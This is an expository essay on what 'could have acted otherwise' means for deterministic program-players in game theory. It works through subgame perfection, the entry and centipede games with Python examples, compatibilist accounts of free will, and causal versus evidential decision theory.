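# What "could have acted otherwise" means in game-theoretic models of deterministic agents

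## What does game theory ask when it asks what a player would have done?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several agents make choices and each agent's result depends on what the others choose. Game theorists call the agents players, and a player may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Game theorists judge a player's choice by comparing it with the alternatives. For example, a firm did well to stay out of a market if it would have done no better by entering. Since the firm did not enter, the claim about how it would have done is what philosophers call a counterfactual, a conditional about what would be the case if something false were true.

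This question rarely comes up with human players, since it is natural to assume that a manager who kept her firm out of a market could have entered it. A deterministic agent is a harder case because its program and input fix its action. If it ran again in the same circumstances, it would return the same output. The game theorist still wants to compare that output with another, and it is unclear what the comparison is about.

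Game theory also relies on claims about what players would do in situations that never arise. An incumbent firm may keep a rival out of its market by threatening a price war. If the threat works, there is no war, and whether the rival was right to stay out depends on what the incumbent would have done if the rival had entered. Such claims are fairly easy to make sense of when the players are programs, though showing this takes some definitions.

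### Trees, strategies and equilibria

The simplest setting is a finite game with perfect information, in which players move in turn and each knows every earlier move. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, define such a game using a game tree, which starts from a single node called the root. Each node where the game continues belongs to one player, and the branches below it are that player's possible moves. Each node where the game ends has a numerical payoff for each player, and players prefer larger payoffs.

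A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action at every point where the player might have to move, whether or not play gets there. Formally, if *V*ᵢ is the set of nodes at which player *i* moves, a strategy *s*ᵢ is a function that assigns to each node in *V*ᵢ one of the nodes directly below it. Choosing one strategy for each player determines a single path from the root to an end of the game. Nodes not on this path are called off-path, but the strategies still specify the players' moves there.

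Under this definition, a strategy includes moves even for turns that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A player who can stop or continue at each of three successive turns has 2³ = 8 strategies. One of them is to stop at her first turn, continue at her second and stop at her third, although stopping at the first turn ends the game. Apt and Simon call this notion "overdefined" and describe reduced strategies, which omit moves that the player's earlier moves rule out. The player in the example has only four reduced strategies. But Apt and Simon return to full strategies to define subgame perfection, which tests a player's strategy even at points that she could reach only by departing from it.

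The rest of the discussion uses one small game, taken from the German economist Reinhard Selten's work on chain stores. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982) describes a single round of it. A potential entrant either enters a market or stays out. If it enters, the firm already there, the incumbent, either acquiesces or fights. If it stays out, the incumbent has no move. Suppose staying out gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 2, a fight gives each of them −1, and acquiescence gives each of them 1. The table lists the payoffs for every pair of strategies, with the entrant's first.

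| | Incumbent: Fight if In | Incumbent: Accommodate if In |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Entrant: Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could get more by switching to another strategy while the others kept theirs. Such a hypothetical switch is called a deviation. In the pair (Out, Fight), the entrant stays out and the incumbent's rule is to fight if the entrant comes in. An entrant that switched to In would get −1 instead of 0. An incumbent that switched to Accommodate would still get 2, because the entrant is out and the rule never applies. Neither would gain, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The pair (In, Accommodate) is another, because the entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by staying out, and the incumbent would get −1 instead of 1 by fighting. At each of the two remaining pairs, at least one player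 would gain by switching.

Only each player's ranking of the outcomes matters here, not the exact payoffs. *Subgame Perfection*, an online textbook chapter, uses a coffee van as the entrant and an established café as the incumbent. The van gets 1 and the café gets 5 if the van stays away, while each gets 2 if they share the market and 0 in a price war. A short Python calculation gives the same two equilibria for these payoffs.

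However, (Out, Fight) depends on a threat that is not credible. The entrant stays out for fear of a fight, but if it entered, fighting would give the incumbent −1 and accommodating would give it 1. Selten's remedy was to require that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that starts at some node and includes everything below it. Strategies that meet this requirement are a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The subgame after In contains only the incumbent's decision, and Fight is the worse option there, so (Out, Fight) fails the test and (In, Accommodate) passes. (Out, Fight) fails because of an instruction for a point that play never reaches, even though changing that instruction to Accommodate while the entrant stayed out would not change anyone's payoff.

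Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, recalled that he had introduced the idea in 1965 to exclude disequilibrium behaviour on unreached subgames. He renamed it "subgame perfect" and reserved "perfect" for a stricter concept, because the old one had left some difficulties about unreached parts of a game unsolved. He also noted that one cannot detect subgame perfection in the normal form, a table like the one above. The table for the entry game, for example, also fits a game in which the two firms commit themselves simultaneously, neither seeing the other's choice. The incumbent then never faces an entrant that is already in, so the only subgame is the whole game and (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect.

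The usual way to find subgame-perfect equilibria is backward induction, which solves a game from its last moves to its first. Apt and Simon's algorithm picks a node whose branches all lead straight to ends of the game, chooses a branch with the highest payoff for the player who moves there, copies that branch's payoffs onto the node, and removes everything below it. It repeats these steps until only the root is left. In the entry game, it starts at the incumbent's node, where Accommodate gives the incumbent 1 and Fight gives −1, so the node receives the payoffs (1, 1). The entrant then compares 1 for In with 0 for Out and goes in. Apt and Simon prove that in a finite game the possible runs of this algorithm yield exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. There may be several runs if players are indifferent between moves, but the entry game has no such ties, so (In, Accommodate) is its only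 subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The players as programs

Now let both players be deterministic programs, and let them play the equilibrium with the empty threat. In Python they might look like this, with a third program to work out the payoffs:

```
def entrant():
    return "Out"

def incumbent(entrant_move):
    if entrant_move == "In":
        return "Fight"

def play(entrant, incumbent):
    if entrant() == "Out":
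        return (0, 2)
    if incumbent("In") == "Fight":
        return (-1, -1)
    return (1, 1)
```

Running `play(entrant, incumbent)` gives (0, 2), and the incumbent's program never runs. Calling `incumbent("In")` shows what the incumbent would have done if the entrant had come in, and it returns "Fight". This is a counterfactual about an input, meaning that it concerns what a program would return if given an input it does not actually receive. The program itself does not have to be different. The incumbent's reply to In is definite, just as a pocket calculator has a definite answer to a sum that nobody has keyed in.

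The program must return an output for every input the game could give it, since a program that crashed or looped forever on "In" would not be a strategy. The input must also include everything the program responds to. If the incumbent's program also read the day's share prices, a test run on another day might give a different reply.

The entrant's case is different because it involves a counterfactual about a program's output. `entrant()` returns "Out" every time it is called, and we want to know what would have happened if it had returned "In" on the same input. That supposition conflicts with the text of the program, so no run of the program can make it true.

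Making the entrant's program more sophisticated doesn't help either. Suppose the program first stored the value −1 for In and 0 for Out, then returned the move with the larger value. The −1 would be an estimate of the payoff from going in, and the program would use it to choose Out. But the estimate would concern an event that the program's own text rules out, and we would still have to explain why −1 is the right estimate and 1 is wrong.

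An obvious approach is to run `play` with a different entrant, a program whose only line returns "In". The result is (−1, −1). This is what happens with the second program, but it is disputable whether it also answers the question about the first. It seems convincing here because the incumbent's program stays the same whichever entrant it meets. If the incumbent could read the entrant's code, as in some models of games between programs, it might behave differently with a new entrant, and replacing the whole program would no longer be equivalent to changing its output.

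Writing down a player's strategy requires only counterfactuals about inputs, since a strategy lists what the program returns at each point where it might have to move. Testing for a Nash equilibrium also requires a counterfactual about an output. To check the entrant's side of (Out, Fight), we suppose that its program returned In, look up the incumbent's reply, which is Fight, and find that the entrant would get −1. If the firms moved simultaneously, there would be no reply to look up, and the check would need only the counterfactual about the output. The incumbent passes the check trivially, because its program does not run when the entrant plays Out, and changing what it would return on In leaves its payoff at 2.

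Subgame perfection puts the second kind of counterfactual inside the first. Suppose the incumbent's program received In, which it does not, and then returned Accommodate, although its text gives Fight. Its payoff would be 1 instead of −1, so Fight was a mistake. Apt and Simon give a lemma, the one-deviation property, that we can use to count these comparisons. In a finite game, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if, at every node, the player who moves there cannot gain by changing only that move while all later moves follow the strategies. The entry game has two nodes with two moves each, so there are two comparisons, In against Out and Fight against Accommodate.

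We can check what a program would do at a point that play never reaches. The difficulty is in comparing the move a program makes with the moves it does not make. Nash equilibrium already requires that comparison at points that play does reach, so dropping subgame perfection would not remove the difficulty.

### Which kind of "if"?

Robert Aumann wrote in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that "one really cannot discuss rationality, or indeed decision making, without substantive conditionals and counterfactuals". In the same paper, he proved that common knowledge of rationality leads players to the backward-induction outcome. The economist Giacomo Bonanno quotes the remark in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* and points out that a standard model of a game provides little counterfactual information. Such a model consists of a set of states, each of which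 fixes what every player chooses and which states every player considers possible. It can show that a player has chosen A and expects her opponent to choose C. But whether A was rational depends on what would have happened had she chosen B, which the model does not specify.

The material conditional, the "if … then" of elementary logic, cannot fill the gap, because it is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since the entrant returns Out, "if the entrant returns In, it gets −1" is true, and so is the same sentence with 1 or a million in place of −1. Because every such statement about the payoff from In is true, the material conditional cannot be used to rank In against Out.

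Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, defends using the material conditional when an agent has not yet decided what to do. His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The left tap has no label, and the right tap is marked "c", which Bob takes to mean cold. He considers two states possible: he turns the left tap and gets hot water, or he turns the right tap and gets cold water. "If I turn the left tap, I get hot water" is true in both states, but "If I turn the left tap, I get cold water" is false in the first. Bob therefore believes the first conditional but not the second, and can choose on that basis, although he chooses wrongly because "c" stands for *caldo*, which means hot.

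The construction rests on Bonanno's explicit assumption that, for every available action, the agent considers possible some state in which he takes it. If Bob considers no state possible in which he turns the left tap, every material conditional that begins "if Bob turns the left tap" is true for him. The assumption also fails for an observer who knows that the entrant's program returns Out, and for a program that has worked out its own output, because both have ruled out any state in which the program returns something else. Bonanno's *Rational play in games* extends the approach to games with several moves. It describes each state by the play that occurs and gives players beliefs only at the points that play reaches, so it doesn't need counterfactuals. Bonanno calls this aim less ambitious than the usual one, and it does leave out what players would do at unreached points, which is the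 subject of subgame perfection.

A counterfactual differs from an ordinary "if" statement about what did happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows. In the entry game, an analyst who is sure that the entrant never goes in when the incumbent would fight can correctly say "if it did go in, the incumbent is accommodating". It does not follow that the incumbent would have accommodated if the entrant had gone in. On the majority view, judging whether the entrant should have gone in requires the "would have" conditional, though Bonanno sides with those who think that deliberation uses the "did" conditional.

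The most widely used account of the "would" conditional goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If *p* were the case, *q* would be the case" is true at a state *ω* when *q* holds in all the closest states in which *p* holds, where closeness means, roughly, similarity to *ω*. The set of these closest states is written *f*(*ω*, *p*), where *f* is called a selection function. Stalnaker required exactly one closest state, whereas Lewis allowed ties.

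Under the Stalnaker-Lewis rule, the conditional covers only the closest states in which *p* holds. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can therefore be true even if the match would not have lit in a room without oxygen, because states without oxygen are further away. If the conditional covered every possible state in which *p* holds, the speaker would be committed to the match lighting there too. In the same way, "if the entrant had gone in, the incumbent would have fought" and "if the entrant had gone in and somebody had rewritten the incumbent's program, the incumbent would have accommodated" can both be true.

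When the rule is applied to the entry game, the payoff the entrant would have got by entering depends on the selection function. The actual state is (Out, Fight), and In holds at two states, (In, Fight) and (In, Accommodate). If (In, Fight) is the closest, the entrant would have got −1 and was right to stay out. If (In, Accommodate) is the closest, it would have got 1, so staying out was a mistake. If they tie, neither payoff is the one it would have got. The semantics is compatible with all three cases, but the definition of Nash equilibrium in effect selects (In, Fight), because it changes one player's strategy and keeps the others' fixed.

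Bonanno observes that moving to the closest state in which a player acts differently means giving up some fact about the original state. For example, an entrant that expects a fight acts rationally by staying out. If we suppose that it enters, we must give up either its rationality or its expectation of a fight, and the supposition alone does not settle which.

Whether a player's choice is rational depends on the counterfactuals she believes, which may be false. Bonanno imagines a player whose opponent is a computer that receives her move as input and copies it. Each side can cooperate or defect, and she gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. She would do better by cooperating, because the computer would then cooperate too. But if she believes that it will defect whatever she does, defecting is rational for her, even though the computer's program makes that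 belief false.

The account has a more serious gap for a deterministic player. In Lewis's version, a conditional whose supposition holds in no possible state is true whatever its "then" part. Suppose we count as possible only those states in which `entrant()` is the program printed above and the machine runs it correctly. The program never returns "In" in those states, so "If it had returned In, it would have got 1" is true, and so is the same sentence with −1. The material conditional was useless for the same reason. Philosophers call a counterfactual with a logically impossible supposition a counterpossible. To avoid one here, we have to count as possible some states in which the program has a different text or the machine makes an error, and these states may differ in what else they change. We don't have to do this for `incumbent("In")`, because the program can receive that input without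 being changed.

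## How can a determined agent have alternatives at all?

Philosophers met this difficulty earlier, in the debate about free will. *Freedom and Miracles* defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens afterwards. Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen used this thesis to argue that nobody in a deterministic world can act otherwise. The distant past and the laws entail what a person does today. She has no choice about the past or the laws, so she has no choice about what they entail, including her own action. This argument, known as the consequence argument, also applies to a program, whose text and input entail its output.

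Compatibilists think that an agent can have alternatives even if determinism is true, so they have to explain what "could have done otherwise" means. We can try out their answers on a version of the entrant that separates choosing a move from carrying it out:

```
def choose():
    value = {"In": -1, "Out": 0}
    return max(value, key=value.get)

def act(choice):
    return choice

def entrant():
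    return act(choose())
```

Here `choose()` returns "Out", the move with the larger stored value, and `act` passes it on.

### If it had chosen to

G. E. Moore proposed in *Ethics* (1912) that "she could have done otherwise" often means "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to". The entrant passes this test, because `act("In")` returns "In". Moore's analysis replaces a counterfactual about the whole program's output with one about the input to part of the program, which we can check by running that part. The test also distinguishes this entrant from one with no licence to trade, whose `act` returns "Out" whatever it receives. Both stay out, but the unlicensed entrant fails the test.

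J. L. Austin objected in *Ifs and Cans* (1956) with the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer did try, so he can't mean that he would have succeeded if he had tried. Austin took him to mean that he could have holed it under exactly the same conditions.

Roderick Chisholm raised a different problem, that the conditional can be true of someone who could not have chosen otherwise. Keith Lehrer's example is a man who declines a bowl of red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing physically restrains him. But his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

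The entrant is in the same position as Lehrer's man. `choose()` has no input and always returns "Out", and Moore's test starts only after it has run. We could apply the test again and say that `choose()` would have returned "In" if the stored value for In had been higher. But the program's text fixes that value too, so the same question arises about the value.

Lehrer also gave a logical argument, which Christian List adapts in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011). The statements "the agent does not try to do X" and "if the agent does not try to do X, she cannot do X" together entail that she cannot do X, but they are consistent with "if she tried to do X, she would succeed". So "she can do X" does not mean the same as that last conditional. The argument concerns only meaning, so it works whether or not the two statements are true of anybody.

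The analysis is still useful for identifying which moves the program's later parts would carry out. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's definition of "can" for automata likewise starts after the agent's own decision. But the analysis doesn't explain how `choose()` could have returned "In", or what else would have been different if it had.

### Slightly different circumstances

Daniel Dennett rejected Austin's demand that we keep the conditions exactly the same. A golfer who wonders whether he could have holed a putt wants to know how good he is at putts like that one, and he would not learn that from a replay with every atom in the same place. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, trace incompatibilism to confusions about possibility. According to List, they hold that we should judge what was possible by a "broad method", which considers a range of situations close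 to the actual one, rather than a "narrow method", which allows no variation.

Their model of a deterministic universe is a computer playing chess. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their remark that a computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, which produces the same sequence every time the machine restarts. A chess program that relies on these numbers can still play differently from one game to the next, because it uses a different part of the sequence each time. If the program didn't castle in one position but often castles in similar ones, then on the broad method it could have castled in that position too.

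The entrant above has no circumstances to vary, so suppose it takes an input, its estimate *p* of the probability that the incumbent will fight. Entering is then worth *p*(−1) + (1 − *p*)(1) = 1 − 2*p* and staying out is worth 0, so the entrant enters if 1 − 2*p* is positive. At *p* = 0.52, entering is worth −0.04 and the entrant stays out. At *p* = 0.49, entering is worth 0.02 and it enters. A small change in the estimate is therefore enough to change the move at 0.52, but it would take a large one at 0.95. On Dennett's reading, the entrant could have entered at 0.52, but hardly at 0.95.

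All of these are counterfactuals about inputs, so they are well defined once somebody has chosen the range. But the answer can depend on that choice: the firm could have entered if we let *p* vary by 0.03 around 0.52, but not if we let it vary by only 0.01. List calls the approach "somewhat ad hoc" for this kind of reason.

A worse problem for game theory is that Dennett's reading doesn't rank the moves available in the actual circumstances. At *p* = 0.52 the program stays out, and we want to know what it would have got by going in. Testing it at other inputs can't show us that. At *p* = 0.49, for example, it goes in because going in is the better move there. Such tests do show how sensitive a program is to its circumstances, which is useful to know about a chess program.

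### A small miracle

David Lewis responded to the consequence argument in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). If a person in a deterministic world had acted otherwise, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis held that the laws would have been different. On his account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small event that the actual laws forbid would have occurred. He called such an event a divergence miracle.

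Lewis distinguished two abilities to answer the worry that this would let people work miracles. He accepted that a person can do something such that, if she did it, some event would have broken a law. That event would come before her act, and her act would not cause it. He denied that she can break a law, which would require her act to be or cause a law-breaking event. In his view, acting otherwise requires only the first ability, and the consequence argument shows only that nobody has the second.

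Suppose the entrant runs on a deterministic machine, and a charge in one memory cell flips just before the comparison, so that the stored −1 becomes a 1. `choose()` returns "In", the incumbent's program runs as written, and the entrant gets −1, which is the payoff that the test for Nash equilibrium uses. On Lewis's account, the selection function picks the closest state, which matches the actual world until a late, local fault. The supposition is not a counterpossible, because the machine errs while the program's text stays the same.

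Philosophers dispute whether Lewis can keep his two abilities apart. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends him against van Inwagen's claim that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that, given his own view of laws, Lewis cannot rule out that we have this ability. To solve this problem, she proposes a broadly conditional account of abilities, but incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts for the reasons Chisholm and Lehrer gave.

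### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List thinks that the conditional analysis makes it too easy for an agent to count as having alternatives. He wants it to be possible, without any "if", for the agent to do otherwise, and he thinks that determinism in physics allows this. He argues that physics and the study of agents describe the world at different levels of detail. Many arrangements of particles can realise the same state of an agent, so a description of the agent may leave open what the agent will do, even though a description of the particles settles it.

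A machine with four physical states is enough to show how this works.

| Physical state | Next physical state | Agent-level state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Deciding |
| 2 | 4 | Deciding |
| 3 | 3 | In |
| 4 | 4 | Out |

Each physical state has exactly one successor, so the machine is deterministic. If it starts in state 1, it must go to state 3 and stay there, and if it starts in state 2, it must go to state 4 and stay there. If we describe the machine using only the right-hand column, both histories begin with "Deciding", but one continues with "In" and the other with "Out", so the state "Deciding" has two possible successors.

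List states this formally. A history *h* gives the physical state *h*(*t*) at each time *t*, and a function *σ* maps each physical state to an agent-level state. Applying *σ* at each time turns a physical history into an agent-level history. An action is agentially possible at time *t* if the agent performs it in some agent-level history that matches the actual one up to *t*. In the machine, going in and staying out are both agentially possible at the start, although only one is physically possible.

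An obvious objection is that the second successor reflects only our ignorance, since anyone who knew whether the machine was in state 1 or state 2 would know what it would do next. List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that this restates the machine's physical determinism, which he has already granted. Indeterminism at the agent's level means that one agent-level state does not fix the next, and this is true of the machine no matter how much anyone knows about it.

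He adds that we should accept as real whatever our best theories of a subject cannot do without. Nobody thinks unemployment is unreal just because it isn't a concept in quantum mechanics, and theories of human behaviour likewise depend on agents having several options. There may not even be a most fundamental level. List and Marcus Pivato showed that one can coherently describe a world with an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic.

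A critic could accept that the theories mention options but hold that the agent merely imagines them. List answers that decision theorists already have a separate term, "consideration set", for the options an agent has in mind, which suggests that they regard the full set of options as really available.

These replies show that the branching is a fact about the coarser description, but it is less clear that they give an alternative to a machine that is actually in state 2. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely, the probability of In is one half given "Deciding", but zero given "Deciding" and state 2. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, agrees with List that freedom requires an outright possibility of doing otherwise, but uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism rules this out at the agent's level too.

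List's account faces a further obstacle if the agent is a program. In his model, an agent-level history is possible only if some possible physical history realises it. If our description of the entrant includes its program, every physical state of a machine that runs the program correctly leads to Out, so any group of these states has only one successor. List concedes that determinism at the psychological level would threaten the ability to do otherwise, and a deterministic agent is deterministic at the level at which we describe it as an agent.

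We have to leave the program out of the description to recover the second successor. The linguist Angelika Kratzer, whose account of "can" List draws on, holds that "A can do B" is always short for "A can do B in view of X", and is true if A's doing B is consistent with X. In view of the rules of the entry game, the entrant can go in, even though it can't in view of its program. A game tree lists what players can do in view of the rules, so a game theorist may call In an available move without contradicting the programmer.

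Incompatibilists hold that none of these readings supplies a real alternative. The philosopher Susan Hurley, whom List quotes, held that the ability to do otherwise requires a causal possibility of doing so, "holding all else constant". Moore's reading instead changes the agent's choice, Dennett's the circumstances, Lewis's the laws, and List's the underlying physical state. List (2023) explains in *Agential possibilities* that Helen Steward goes further and argues that determinism excludes agency itself, because to act is to settle something that was open until then.

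A game theorist could accept all this and still compare what the entrant got by staying out with what it would have got by going in, since the comparison does not require the entrant to be free. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, challenges this comparison. He describes deciding as trying to estimate two values, one for each option. If determinism holds, one of the two is undefined, so he concludes that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate.

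### Betting on the past

In the entry game, it makes little difference how we imagine the entrant going in. The incumbent's program fights and the entrant gets −1 whether a memory cell fails or the machine starts in a different physical state. The readings give different answers when a payoff depends on what fixed the choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised such cases to test two theories of rational decision.

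Evidential decision theory values an act by the results that the agent would expect if she learned that she was going to perform it. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. With *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of act *a* in state *s*, the two values are

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *s*)  (evidential)

*U*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)  (causal)

where, in the causal formula, the states describe matters that the agent's choice cannot influence. Suppose a gene causes both headaches and a taste for liquorice. Eating liquorice is then evidence of a coming headache, and the evidential formula counts this against eating it. The causal formula does not, because the liquorice doesn't cause the headache.

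In "Betting on the Past", from Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Alice is certain that determinism is true and must take one of two bets on a proposition *P*. The table gives her winnings in dollars.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | 10 | −1 |
| **Bet 2** | 1 | −10 |

*P* is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2 now.

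Alice cannot influence the past, so the causal formula uses the same probability of *P* for both bets. If that probability is *q*, Bet 1 is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10. Bet 1 is therefore worth 9 dollars more whatever *q* is. But if Alice takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so *P* is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins a dollar. The evidential value is therefore −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. Ahmed concludes in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* that causal decision theory "stands refuted", because it recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

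Now suppose Alice is a program finished yesterday, and let *P* be the proposition that its text makes it return "Bet 2". If such a program runs correctly, its bet can pay only 1 or −1. A payoff of 10 or −10 would require the program to output a different bet from the one its text determines, yet Bet 1 comes out ahead only if we count these payoffs.

Lewis's reading allows for such cases. If Alice takes Bet 2 and we ask what would have happened had she taken Bet 1, we keep the past, including *P*, and add a small miracle, so she would have won 10 dollars. List does not discuss the bet, but his model suggests a different answer. Each branch open to an agent has a physical past that leads to it by the actual laws, just as "In" comes with state 1 in the four-state machine. On the branch where Alice takes Bet 1, *P* was false all along and she loses a dollar.

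*Decision-making under determinism* explains that causal decision theory ought to hold both the past and the laws fixed, because an agent controls neither. Under determinism, however, the past and the laws jointly entail the choice, so we cannot vary the choice while holding both fixed. We could keep the laws and let the past vary, but then we would be varying something the agent does not control.

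Ahmed's second kind of case, betting on the laws, is awkward for anyone who lets the laws vary. In Adam Elga's version, from *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, *D* is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws without exceptions, and the agent's evidence favours *D*. She affirms *D* by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. A correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. If we hold the past fixed and allow a small miracle, the payoffs are as follows.

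| | Raise hand (affirm *D*) | Keep hand down (deny *D*) |
|---|---|---|
| ***D* is true and she will raise her hand** | 1 | 1 |
| ***D* is true and she will keep it down** | 0 | 0 |
| ***D* is false** | 0 | 1 |

The top row has a 1 on the right because a miracle would have made *D* false, and her denial correct, if she had kept her hand down. In the middle row, raising her hand would also have required a miracle, so she would have affirmed something false. Raising her hand is never better than keeping it down, and it is worse if *D* is false. She should therefore deny *D* unless she is completely certain of it, even if her evidence makes it 99 per cent likely. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* reports Ahmed's view that she should obviously affirm *D*.

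### Can causal decision theory be repaired?

Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary with the choice would give the intuitive answer to both bets, but causal decision theorists have a reason to resist it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a smaller sum. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that she would take both. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the closed box. But if the predictor based its prediction on the past and the laws, letting the past vary with the choice would make the contents of the box vary too. Elga argues that no theory that values options by supposing that the agent takes them can give the causal theorist's preferred answers to both a bet on the laws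 and a case like this.

In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021), Toby Solomon argues that the theory can't compare the bets, because their expected values are undefined. Some pairs of an act and a state contradict each other, such as taking Bet 1 when the past has determined that Alice takes Bet 2. No sensible payoff can be assigned to a contradiction, yet the reasoning that supports taking both boxes also gives these pairs a probability above zero. This is close to Pruss's complaint, though Solomon needs only the possibility that the choice is predetermined. He sees three ways out, all with drawbacks. Agents could always assume that their choices are not predetermined, whatever their evidence. They could give up the argument for taking both boxes. Or they could count impossible outcomes, which leads back to the wrong answers in Ahmed's cases.

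Several later proposals drop the impossible pairs. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment values an option by the probability that a good outcome follows in possible worlds where the agent takes it and every fact that her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. These facts include the past and the laws, and he adds that she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. Bet 1 is compatible with them only if *P* is false, so Alice should value it at −1. By the same reasoning she should value Bet 2 at 1, so she should prefer Bet 2. Kment also intends his rule to keep the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem.

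Sandgren and Williamson's "selective" causal decision theory is another attempt to handle predetermined choices. Solomon grants in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* that it avoids Ahmed's counterexamples, but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes. A perfect predictor makes this hard to achieve. If the contents of the closed box and the laws together entail the choice, the only possible outcomes are taking one box with a million in it and taking two boxes with the closed one empty. Comparing those outcomes favours taking one box.

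Others blame the theory of counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* points out that, on the standard semantics, deterministic laws are "modally fragile", meaning that they would have been different if anyone had acted otherwise. The paper offers two remedies. One adds impossible worlds, in which the agent acts otherwise and the laws still hold. The other redescribes the problem using rigid designators, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* gives a similar diagnosis for choices whose consequences the agent already knows. It argues that some of the supposed problems for causal decision theory are problems for theories of counterfactuals, and that others are old problems in a new form.

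Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) answers Elga without a new semantics. Fusco treats the laws as predictors of the agent's choice and notes that the agent's probabilities can change as the agent comes to expect one act or another. She can therefore reject the assumption in Elga's proof that the causal theorist must evaluate both cases by asking what would have happened from the same starting probabilities.

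Kment's rule is perhaps the easiest of these to apply to a program, since the program's text is one of the facts that its choice does not affect. Suppose Alice is a program that has not yet worked out which bet it will return. It can assume first that its text gives Bet 1, then that its text gives Bet 2, and compare −1 with 1. An observer who has read the text can't do this for both bets, because one of the assumptions contradicts what he has read.

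## What should the others conclude from a move that no rational player would make?

Alice bets alone, so nobody has to respond if she does something that her program rules out. In a game, another player may see such a move and have to choose a reply. The best reply depends on why the move happened, which a game tree doesn't show.

The usual example is the centipede game, which goes back to Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). In a three-move version, player 1 moves first and third, and player 2 moves second. Whoever has the move can take, which ends the game, or pass. The game also ends if player 1 passes at the third move.

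| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes at the second move | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 takes at the third move | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 passes at the third move | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction starts at the third move, where player 1 would take because 3 is better than 2. At the second move, player 2 would therefore take, since taking gives 2 and passing gives 1. At the first move, player 1 therefore takes, since taking gives 1 and passing gives 0. The game ends immediately, although both players would do better if they reached the third move.

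To justify taking at once, player 1 has to know what player 2 would do if she passed. According to backward induction, player 2 would take because he would expect player 1 to take at the third move. But she would already have passed once, which by the same argument a rational player never does. Player 2 might conclude that she is inclined to pass and will do it again.

Let *q* be the probability he assigns to Player 1 passing again. Passing is then worth (1 − *q*)(1) + *q*(4) = 1 + 3*q* to him, which is more than 2 if *q* is above one third. If she passes at the first move, planning to take at the third, she gets 3 if he passes and 0 if he takes, so passing is better for her if she thinks he will pass with a probability above one third. The move that backward induction ruled out as irrational may therefore be sensible. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward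 induction paradox*, find the same two thresholds in a similar game. They trace the paradox to work by Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny in the 1980s.

The paradox also arises if player 1 is a deterministic program:

```
def player_1(turn):
    return "Take"
```

Calling `player_1(3)` returns "Take", so the program specifies what player 1 would do at the third move. But `player_1(1)` also returns "Take", so a machine that ran the program correctly would never reach the third move. If player 2 sees a pass, either the machine has made an error or it is running a different program. He can still look up what the printed program does at the third move, but he now has a reason to doubt that his opponent will do the same.

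### The objections to backward induction

Backward induction assumes that players would choose rationally at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg report the objection that some of these points may be reachable only if a player has acted irrationally, and the others would then have no reason to keep assuming that everyone is rational.

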